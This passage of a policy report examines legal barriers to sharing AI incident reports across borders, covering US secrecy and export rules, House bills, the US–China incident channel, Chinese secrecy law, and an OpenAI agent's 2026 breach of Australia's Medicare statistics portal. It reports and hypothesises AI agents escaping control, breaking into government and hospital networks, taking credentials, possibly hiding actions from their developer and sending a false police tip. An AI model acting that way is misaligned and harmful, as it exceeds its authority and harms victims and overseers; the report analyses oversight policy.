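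The older Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 is even clearer about warnings. It protects security information that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, and expressly mark for protection. An official who wrongly discloses this information can go to prison. But the Act allows something almost exactly like a sanitised warning, because the government may warn companies, "other governmental entities" and the public if it protects the source and leaves out proprietary details. New York's RAISE Act also uses the phrase "other governmental entities", and in both laws it is unclear whether the phrase covers foreign ministries. A public warning would reach Belmar either way.

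The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can share confidential investigative material with foreign law enforcement agencies under the SAFE WEB Act of 2006. The foreign agency must promise to protect the material, which has to help it enforce laws against fraud, deception or similar practices. If a developer had lied to customers about its safeguards, the FTC might be able to send evidence to Belmar's consumer regulator. The Act probably wouldn't cover a hospital emergency that involved no deception.

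### Details that no company can release

The government's rules on classified information and exports still apply when a company consents. They mostly affect the technical detail that makes a full report useful.

Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, lets designated officials classify information that the government produces or controls if its unauthorised release could damage national security. Eligible subjects include infrastructure vulnerabilities and scientific matters relating to national security. A company's account of an escape isn't automatically classified, but an NSA analysis of the same escape might well be, especially if it describes how the agency confirmed the flaw or whether it has used the flaw itself. A separate statute makes it a crime for a federal employee to give classified information to a foreign government's representative without specific authority.

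The rules for nuclear weapons information are stricter. American law treats much of it as classified from the moment it exists, even if the government had no part in creating it. If an incident report quoted a model's working instructions for part of a nuclear bomb, officials would have to treat that passage as a nuclear secret and could share it with another state only under the agreements that the Atomic Energy Act requires.

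Intelligence agencies already pass on the rest by writing a version of a classified report that omits sources and methods, so that readers without the full clearance can receive it. This version traditionally appears below a "tear line" on the page. An agency that classifies its file on the escape could still tell Belmar in a few lines to disconnect the backups, but someone with authority has to approve the release, which takes time.

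Export controls restrict the transfer of certain software and technical knowledge abroad, or to foreign nationals inside the United States. In June 2026, the administration used them to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide because it couldn't screen out foreign users and foreign employees in real time. The Commerce Department lifted the last of these restrictions on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider.

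Those controls applied to models, not to written descriptions of a model's failure. A preserved checkpoint is a model, so a file of evidence containing one could have needed a licence that month. The episode also shows that a company might clear a transfer to Belmar's investigators and find it forbidden days later.

The rules are looser for software flaws. The Commerce Department's controls on technology for hacking tools exclude "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", which cover exchanges with the people who have to fix the problem. The general export regulations also don't cover freely available information, such as a public alert. Some exceptions also help federal agencies send controlled items to other governments. The controls are therefore more likely to affect a company that sends Belmar working attack code or a model than a federal official who sends a two-sentence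 message.

### The Super Intelligence Force's reporting process

President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. He had already ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, heads the force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its other leaders come from the FTC, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Days before the announcement, six technology companies had signed a one-page accord promising internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

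Hoefer reports that the Force soon declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It didn't announce a penalty for companies that fail to disclose, and a White House task force can't create a legal duty by making a statement. The government has other ways to press a company, as the June export controls showed, and no frontier developer wants to face them over an unreported escape. But the declaration gives companies very little detail about what to file or when.

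Even "immediately" is unclear. In one incident that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. The police counted from July and complained of a delay of roughly two months, though the company could call its notice fairly prompt if the count starts at detection.

At its first formal meeting, the Force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. In a television interview on 17 October, Clayton called incident reporting a central priority and said the Force was considering mandatory rules, according to MeriTalk (2026). He also said officials had told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected and to patch their systems. The Force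 has 120 days to send the President its recommendations, so they are due about 1 February 2027 if the period began on the day of the announcement.

In the meantime, companies can follow the voluntary October practices from CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described earlier. The practices define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. An event doesn't count if the agent was following an attacker's hidden instructions, because the attacker is then the main cause. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Companies can report both to the three agencies.

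Arden's escape would count as a control incident on the first day, before it harmed any patients. This definition would therefore be much more useful to Belmar as an early warning than California's, but reporting is voluntary.

Which officials receive reports first will affect what can be shared abroad. If it is the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, they will have secure lines to close allies, which may not include Belmar, and long experience with tear lines, but they also tend to classify information. A military or intelligence recipient would also fit badly with the EU AI Act, whose gateway allows sharing only with a regulatory authority. Of the offices leading the Force, only the FTC clearly qualifies, and Michael's process might not include it.

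Under *Chrysler*, even a well-designed procedure for telling allies about incidents can't authorise the disclosure of trade secrets if the Force merely publishes it, because it isn't a statute or a regulation. The procedure could still ask each company to consent when filing a report. It could also tell staff which facts they may put in a warning, which would help them under the Trade Secrets Act's knowledge requirement.

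### Three bills, and no foreign recipients

Congress could supply the missing authority with one sentence of legislation, but none of the three main House proposals expressly authorizes sending incident reports abroad.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) comes from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and his co-author, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It followed a much longer draft by the same pair, the House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The details below of that draft's reporting duty come from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

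| | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Secretary of Commerce | An under secretary of commerce for AI security | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Ordinary deadline | 7 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Can an escape count before anyone is hurt? | Yes | Yes, as a loss of control | Yes, as a loss of control |
| Who else may receive it | Other federal agencies | State attorneys general who opt in | State attorneys general who opt in |
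| Effect on state reporting laws | Leaves them in place | Displaces them, with no end date | Displaces state laws aimed at AI model development, for three years |

Moran's bill has the most developed rules on secrecy. It exempts the reports from FOIA and state disclosure laws, preserves trade-secret protection, and keeps a company's report out of most legal proceedings against that company. The Secretary may share reports with "other agencies", including intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and the same protections then bind the receiving agency. But the bill uses the federal Administrative Procedure Act's definition of "agency", which is an authority of the United States government. That definition covers neither Belmar's ministry nor California's Office of Emergency Services.

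A lawyer for the Commerce Department could point to another clause, which lifts the limits on using reports when the Secretary uses them to prevent a risk to "public safety". The clause doesn't confine public safety to the United States, and warning Belmar's hospitals is a natural way to prevent harm. However, the clause only lifts limits imposed by the same paragraph and doesn't grant a power to disclose. The sharing clause also requires transfers to be "consistent with applicable law", so the Trade Secrets Act still applies. The public safety argument would probably justify sending a sanitised warning, but not a full report.

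The reports under Moran's bill would be worth sharing. A company would have to describe the vulnerability, the safeguard that failed and any known method of attack, and add to its report as it learns more. The bill also covers dangerous capabilities and near-misses in which only luck prevented harm.

The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to take "all necessary precautions" to restrict incident reports to personnel with a specific need to know. California has a similar rule for summaries of internal risks, but the federal restriction plainly covers incident reports too. A foreign health official would be hard to describe as personnel. The restriction would also undermine any attempt to authorise foreign sharing by regulation, because a court applying *Chrysler* would look for a grant of power that contemplates disclosure, and this provision limits access.

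The bill's own FOIA exemption covers the assessments that licensed outside auditors prepare but oddly omits incident reports, which would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions. The bill also makes the states the easier route for sharing reports abroad, which the drafters surely didn't intend. The need-to-know rule binds the under secretary but not the state attorneys general who may receive copies. The Trade Secrets Act doesn't bind them either, because they aren't federal employees. Unless the federal regulations attached conditions to the copies, each state's law would decide whether its attorney general could share them with Belmar.

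When there is an imminent risk of death, the FRONTIER Act requires the developer to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction within 24 hours. A call to the FBI would probably be enough, as under SB 53's similar rule.

Of the three, only the Great American AI Act draft deals substantially with cooperation with other countries. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with "allies and international partners" on attacking models to find their weaknesses, sharing best practices and building places to test models. It also provides for coalitions of like-minded governments to develop standards and exchange advice on cybersecurity, and excludes China unless the US trade representative certifies that China complies with world trade rules. Exchanging advice is different from sharing incident reports, however, and the summary of the reporting duty mentions the Center and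 state attorneys general but no foreign recipient.

The FRONTIER Act's treatment of state laws matters to Belmar because New York's broad sharing clause is useful only while New York receives reports. The bill would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include incident reporting. The word "new" could be read to spare existing laws, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace. A state attorney general could still opt in to the federal reports, but New York's financial regulator, which has the sharing clause, could not.

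### After the November elections

None of the three proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Moran introduced his bill on 25 June, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, became a co-sponsor in August, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9477*. Bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

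*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That gives them control of the committees in the next Congress, but the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, and Trump can veto what passes. Moran and Whitesides now help lead a new bipartisan AI safety caucus, which plans to write legislation and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

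Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Her new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one. It might still override the states' reporting duties. If she keeps the July text's 72-hour deadline, California's 15-day deadline will be less stringent. All three state laws also require death or injury before a loss of control counts as an incident, and the July text doesn't. A court could therefore find all three less stringent, in which case New York would keep its power to share reports but no longer receive them. None of the changes Politico reported would let federal officials send those reports abroad instead.

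## The US–China incident channel and Chinese secrecy law

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The published wording gives each government a way to warn the other but doesn't require it to, and it doesn't change either country's secrecy laws. China's laws stop companies and ordinary officials from sending much abroad without approval, although the leadership can approve almost anything it wants to send.

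### What the two governments agreed

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is three sentences long. The two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

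The Chinese text is nearly identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI". It is the seventh of eight items in the state news agency Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) attributes the same wording to the State Council, China's cabinet. Neither passage defines an incident, names an office, sets a deadline or mentions confidentiality. According to the Xinhua list, the armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication as soon as possible, but the item on AI doesn't mention a memorandum.

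Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the arrangement with Vice Premier He Lifeng, has described it in more ambitious terms. Before the summit, he said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026). A day later he called it an "incident line". Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that he added that the two sides still had to define protocols for threats such as uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

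By 10 November, Bessent was describing a direct channel for alerts about "serious incidents", The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wants either side to be able to warn the other promptly of such incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

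The agreed passages don't contain the words "prompt", "serious" or "national security", and adding them would matter. An agent inside a power grid clearly affects national security, but one that scrambles a private clinic's records may not. A channel limited to incidents involving the sender's own models also wouldn't cover Chinese engineers noticing an American model misbehaving before its developer does.

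Chinese accounts of the preparatory talks were vaguer. Xinhua mentioned issues "relating to AI" without specifics, according to Boston 25 News. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Bessent's descriptions are good evidence of what Washington wants, but not of what Beijing has accepted.

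### What the November meeting added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese summary of the talks included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but found no major breakthrough.

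Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that there were no details of what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent reported a more specific agreement between the presidents, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. A limit on military decisions also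 doesn't establish when a civilian official should warn the other country about an escaped agent.

The public accounts of the two summits do not mention a threshold for alerts, a contact point or confidentiality terms. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, and the November announcements did not include this information either. The governments may have settled some of this privately. A US transparency law generally requires the State Department to publish binding international agreements and the more important non-binding ones within 120 days, but there are exceptions, including for classified texts.

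The channel has at least survived a dispute over chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The two presidents still discussed cooperation on AI three days later.

### A way to notify, but no duty to

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum that set up a direct link between their capitals for emergencies but didn't require either government to report anything over it. In 1971, a separate agreement required each to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. The September 2026 wording resembles the 1963 memorandum, because the United States and China agreed to establish a channel without specifying when they must use it.

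A lawyer could argue that even this informal wording is binding, because the International Court of Justice accepted in *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978) that a joint communiqué can be an international agreement, depending on its terms and the circumstances. But the United States and China published separate summaries that don't even use the same name for the technology. If a court found a binding agreement, the obligation would most naturally be to establish the channel and hold the dialogue, so a government that opened the channel but didn't report an escaped agent wouldn't clearly have breached it.

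A channel that neither side has a duty to use can fail when both most need it. In February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary, although the two ministries had agreed in 2008 to set up a telephone link.

Without a binding text, officials also gain no new legal authority. An American official still needs a law that permits the disclosure of trade secrets, and a Chinese official still needs approval to disclose state secrets. Neither country has publicly promised to keep the messages it receives confidential, or not to use them for espionage, sanctions or lawsuits. A European regulator couldn't send confidential information under the AI Act's sharing gateway with so few assurances.

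### What analysts want from the channel

Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the channel depends on each government first requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Washington and Beijing would also need a common threshold for alerts. He expects the channel to need technical staff, who could work from existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. He believes its durability depends on how it protects sensitive information.

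Neither country fully meets the first condition. American state laws miss most escapes that hurt nobody, and federal reporting is voluntary for now.

Chinese measures that took effect in November 2025 require most network operators to report cybersecurity incidents above a set severity within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one. The reports cover the damage, the suspected cause and any known vulnerabilities. If a foreign AI agent cripples a Chinese hospital, the state should soon have a fairly detailed account. But the measures apply to incidents that damage networks and harm the state, society or the economy, which presumably means China's own. A Chinese laboratory whose agent escapes and harms only hospitals abroad could therefore argue that it has nothing to report.

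The analysts VOA interviewed suggest different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo's threshold would trigger a warning on the first day of an escape, while Chan's might not trigger one until after the hospital had closed. The earlier warning would be more useful to the hospital, but a channel that covered every unauthorised access could carry a lot of messages, given how many such incidents AI companies disclosed in 2026. Frequent messages would give staff practice and make each one seem less like an accusation, though senior officials would soon stop reading them.

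One solution is to have technical staff handle routine alerts and involve leaders only in the worst cases. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both presidents. She also distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A channel for accidents is easier to agree on than one for attacks, since governments are unlikely to give notice of their own cyberattacks.

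### Would a warning help a rival?

The main objection to the channel is that a warning exposes the sender's weaknesses to a competitor. If Washington told Beijing about an unpatched flaw in widely used software, Chinese hackers could use it to attack American hospitals. Even a warning that omitted the flaw would reveal that a particular kind of safeguard had failed, and perhaps how quickly the sender noticed. Beijing also has reason to be cautious, because a warning that a Chinese AI agent had broken into American computers could become an argument for tighter chip controls. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent was already calling Chinese models "dangerous" and alleging that they were being used in cyberattacks.

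However, a warning doesn't need technical detail. "An agent may have entered hospital networks through this backup software since 1 March; disconnect it and check your logs" contains nothing about the model's training or safeguards. If the agent is in a hospital's network, the hospital may find the evidence on its own servers anyway, so the sender loses little by confirming it and gives the hospital more time to respond.

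The reply is weaker when naming the software would point attackers to an unpatched flaw. In that case, the sender can list only signs of intrusion, such as the internet addresses the agent used, and name the software once its maker has issued a patch.

Leaving out detail also makes a warning harder to believe, because a state that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same short message and blame a runaway agent. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

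Some details would make the message more credible without revealing much about the model. The sender could give the times of the intrusions and the addresses they came from, and say when it would shut the agent down. If the intrusions stopped on schedule, the recipient would have some reason to believe the explanation. An attacker could fake this, but only by stopping the attack.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. He still thinks dialogue could help the governments understand the risks and build some confidence. If he is right, a channel limited to short warnings is more realistic than one for exchanging full incident reports.

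### What Chinese law lets out of the country

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in February 2024 and in force since 1 May that year, protects matters that affect national security and interests, including science and technology, diplomacy and major government decisions. Information becomes a state secret when an authorised body classifies it at one of three levels. A private AI company's account of an AI system's escape therefore isn't automatically secret, though a ministry's analysis of it may well be.

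The law binds officials, companies and ordinary citizens. Under the 2024 text, a government body that wants to give a state secret to a foreign recipient must follow "relevant state provisions". The previous version required approval from a central or provincial department and a confidentiality agreement with the recipient.

The revision also added a rule that government bodies must take necessary measures to protect "work secrets". This is information that they produce or obtain in their work and that isn't a state secret but would have some adverse effect if it leaked. An official who wants to avoid trouble can nearly always find some adverse effect. The standard is low enough to cover an incident report and perhaps a warning based on one, since a warning could embarrass a Chinese company or reveal that a regulator was slow.

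China's criminal law is a further reason for caution, because an engineer who considers emailing an American hospital can't be sure that an unmarked file is safe to send. The usual sentence for unlawfully supplying state secrets or "intelligence" to a foreign organisation is five to ten years in prison, and courts have interpreted intelligence to include unpublished matters affecting national security and interests. In 2010, a Beijing court sentenced the American geologist Xue Feng to eight years over a commercial database on China's oil industry. His supporters said the authorities classified the data only after he had arranged its sale.

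Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is narrower. It bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authority. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) if the consequences are serious. The article doesn't name the approving authority. It allows Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under a treaty or on the basis of equality and reciprocity.

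Article 36 binds the company and its staff, and the approving authority acts for the state. A Chinese developer would need approval to give its server logs to the FBI, but the article doesn't stop it from contacting an American hospital, which isn't a law enforcement body. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation doesn't enforce the law either, so a Chinese company could report to it more easily than to the FBI. The EU AI Act has the opposite effect, because it lets confidential information go only to foreign regulators. It is less clear whether Bessent's Treasury Department counts as a law enforcement body, because it enforces sanctions and tax law.

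Under other rules, a company must pass a government security assessment before exporting data that the Chinese authorities designate as "important". The assessment can take 45 working days, which is too slow for sharing raw logs in an emergency, but a short warning is unlikely to contain such data.

The strictest rule for this kind of incident may be the 2021 regulation on software vulnerabilities, issued by China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry. It bars people who discover or collect vulnerabilities from giving undisclosed ones to overseas organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. It applies to companies and researchers and isn't aimed at officials who conduct diplomacy.

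The ban appears in a list of conditions for people who publish flaws, so a company that sends a private warning abroad and publishes nothing could argue that the ban doesn't cover it. But it would be odd to forbid transfers abroad only for people who also inform the public, and few Chinese companies would want to test the argument. The ban no longer applies once the flaw is public.

The exception for the maker is useful, but a company that relies on it should also tell the Chinese authorities. In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, complaining that the company hadn't told it promptly about the flaw.

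| Chinese rule | Whom it binds | What can still go abroad |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law | Companies, officials and citizens | Information that isn't secret, and secrets whose transfer the state has approved |
| Work-secrets rule in the same law | Government bodies and their staff | Whatever the body decides would cause no harm, or chooses to release |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Companies and individuals in China | Data for recipients other than foreign courts and enforcement agencies, and any transfer the authority approves |
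| 2021 vulnerability rule | Companies and researchers | Flaws reported to the product's maker, and flaws already public |

These rules make it harder for people below the Chinese leadership to send a warning, but the leadership itself can still declassify a document, approve a transfer or instruct a ministry to use the channel. A US president has less freedom to do this, because Congress has made some disclosures a crime and a president who wants to permit them may have to rely on a disputed constitutional argument.

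### An American agent in Chengdu

Suppose a San Francisco company is testing an AI agent that finds an unknown flaw in backup software made in Texas. The agent escapes and enters the networks of three hospitals in Chengdu, but hasn't hurt anyone.

The first obstacle is that the company knows its agent escaped but may not know where it went. California probably doesn't require a report, since nobody is hurt. Suppose the company voluntarily reports the escape to CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency.

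The Trade Secrets Act then stops CISA from sending the full report, though a sanitised warning would probably be lawful. The company could also consent to CISA sharing more. According to Roytburg, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both told the UN Security Council in September that they wanted shared alerts or incident reporting, so it would be awkward for either company to refuse.

CISA would still need someone to approve a message to Beijing. Bessent negotiated the channel from the Treasury, while CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. Neither government has published which office sends or receives alerts. The White House might want to wait until the Texas company has a patch, so that Chinese hackers can't use the flaw first. The patch could take days or weeks, and no law limits how long the White House can wait.

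Meanwhile, the hospitals in Chengdu may have noticed the disruption. If it is severe enough, they must report it to the Chinese authorities within hours, so Beijing could learn of an intrusion from American IP addresses before Washington has drafted its warning. Beijing would then have to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack. It could ask through the channel, but asking would reveal what its investigators had found.

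If Washington sends the warning, the Chinese office that receives it can pass the protective steps to the hospitals. The office may classify the message first, which would delay those steps but not necessarily keep them from the hospitals. The company could also lawfully warn the hospitals itself, with less diplomatic difficulty.

### A Chinese agent in Ohio

Now suppose the agent belongs to a company in Hangzhou, and it uses the same software to enter three hospitals in Ohio.

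The Chinese authorities may not know about the escape. It has damaged no Chinese network, so the company can argue that the 2025 measures don't require a report. The company has little incentive to report voluntarily, because disclosure could lead to a Chinese investigation and US sanctions.

If the company wants to warn the hospitals itself, the vulnerability rule probably forbids it to describe the undisclosed flaw, but it could tell them which addresses to look for in their logs. This seems lawful if the authorities haven't classified the information, though the company's lawyers would want approval because of the Xue Feng case. If the FBI asked for the agent's activity logs, Article 36 would require approval.

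If the company tells the local internet regulator in Hangzhou, the report goes up to the national regulator in Beijing, because a Hangzhou official has no obvious authority to write to Washington and the report may contain work secrets. It must then reach whichever office operates the channel. That could plausibly be He Lifeng's staff, since he led the talks, but no office has been announced. Any of these offices can hold the report by classifying it or waiting for a decision from its superiors.

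Once the leadership approves a warning, Chinese law no longer prevents Beijing from sending it, so the decision is political. Beijing would be admitting that a Chinese AI system had broken into American hospitals, at a time when American officials are looking for reasons to restrict Chinese AI. Washington has published no promise about how it would use such an admission. If Beijing sent the warning, the American recipient could pass the protective steps to Ohio through CISA.

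The company's quickest lawful option may be to report the flaw to the software maker in Texas, as the vulnerability rule allows, and to China's industry ministry at the same time. The maker could then issue a patch and the hospitals could install it without either government opening the channel. But unless the Hangzhou company also explains how it found the flaw, the hospitals won't know that an agent has already been inside their systems.

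## The breach of Australia's Medicare portal in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of the breach 83 days later, from an email that OpenAI sent to a public mailbox. As in the Arden example, the developer was in one country, the victim was in another and no one was injured.

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach and then waited another four to tell Australia. There is no public evidence that a confidentiality law delayed a warning, and probably no American law required a report.

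### From the break-in to the Prime Minister's office

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent was an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in San Francisco), it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to a different agency, Services Australia.

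The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company searched the records of its past training and evaluation runs. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare breach. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs, offering a briefing and supporting evidence.

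Staff at Services Australia first saw the email the next afternoon, during a daily check of the mailbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber-intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

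The damage seems to have been small. Services Australia rated the impact "low", and Albanese later called the incident unacceptable but its direct implications minor. But OpenAI later described a more serious breach than it had in its email, which reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. The company's later apology, quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI still had no evidence that the agent had reached medical records. By the October hearing, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

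### Did any law require a report?

OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco, so the first law to check is California's SB 53. The table applies the law's definition of a critical safety incident to the known facts.

| Kind of incident | Known facts | Does the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, resulting in death or injury | The agent entered a government server, and the known facts include no theft of weights | No |
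| A catastrophic risk that materialises and causes harm | No known deaths, and no sign of damage near $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent, but there are no known injuries | No |
| Deception of the developer that subverts its controls and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | The agent exploited a flaw in Services Australia's server, and it's unclear whether it also deceived OpenAI | Probably not |

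Whether the breach was an incident of the fourth kind depends on facts that OpenAI holds. The agent may have deceived Services Australia's server by sending it unexpected commands, but the definition requires deception of the developer. The agent may also have hidden its actions from OpenAI. That could explain why the company took 54 days to notice the breach, but it might also be that nobody was looking, since OpenAI had to search billions of runs to find it. The agent's logs could show whether it hid its actions.

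SB 53's exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably wouldn't help OpenAI. The company describes the breach as part of an internal training activity, and a task about medical spending doesn't look like a test of whether a model will deceive its developer.

Even if the agent did deceive OpenAI, the definition also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". California's Office of Emergency Services had already decided that the larger Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, so it is unlikely to treat the Medicare breach as more serious. One could still argue that an agent willing to hack a government to answer a routine research question might one day hack something much more dangerous. The definition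 also applies only to frontier models, and the public accounts don't include the amount of computing used to train this experimental model.

If the breach had qualified for reporting under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. California could then have sent the report to the US federal government, but the Australian government isn't on the law's list of recipients.

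The similar laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect. Federal law imposed no general duty on AI developers to report such an event, and the voluntary federal practices date from October. The cyber incident law Congress passed in 2022 mainly concerns victims, and the victim here was an Australian agency.

The EU may have had the strongest claim to a report, although neither the company nor the victim was European. OpenAI sells general-purpose models there, and the code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 12 August, the deadline would have been 17 August. OpenAI has two good arguments that it didn't have to report. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and this model was unreleased. The breach may also not have been serious enough, since the victim itself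 rated it "low".

Australia did not itself require AI companies to report incidents. According to *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents.

### Did another government know first?

It is unclear from public accounts whether OpenAI reported the breach to California, the US federal government or the EU's AI Office. According to Information Age's timeline, Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. The timeline lists no earlier warning from any of the three.

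Confidentiality rules could explain why there is no public record of a report, even if one was made. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, Article 78 of the EU AI Act restricts what European officials may disclose, and a federal agency could withhold a company's confidential information. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, but it will be anonymised and might leave out an event that the company reported voluntarily and that didn't meet the legal definition of an incident.

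If an American agency did know in August, secrecy law would be a weak excuse for not telling Australia. The two countries are close intelligence partners, and the Australian Signals Directorate deals routinely with its American counterparts. A message such as "An AI agent entered your Medicare statistics server in June through the public reporting page; take it offline and check the logs" contains none of OpenAI's trade secrets, so the Trade Secrets Act probably wouldn't forbid it.

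### What caused the 83 days

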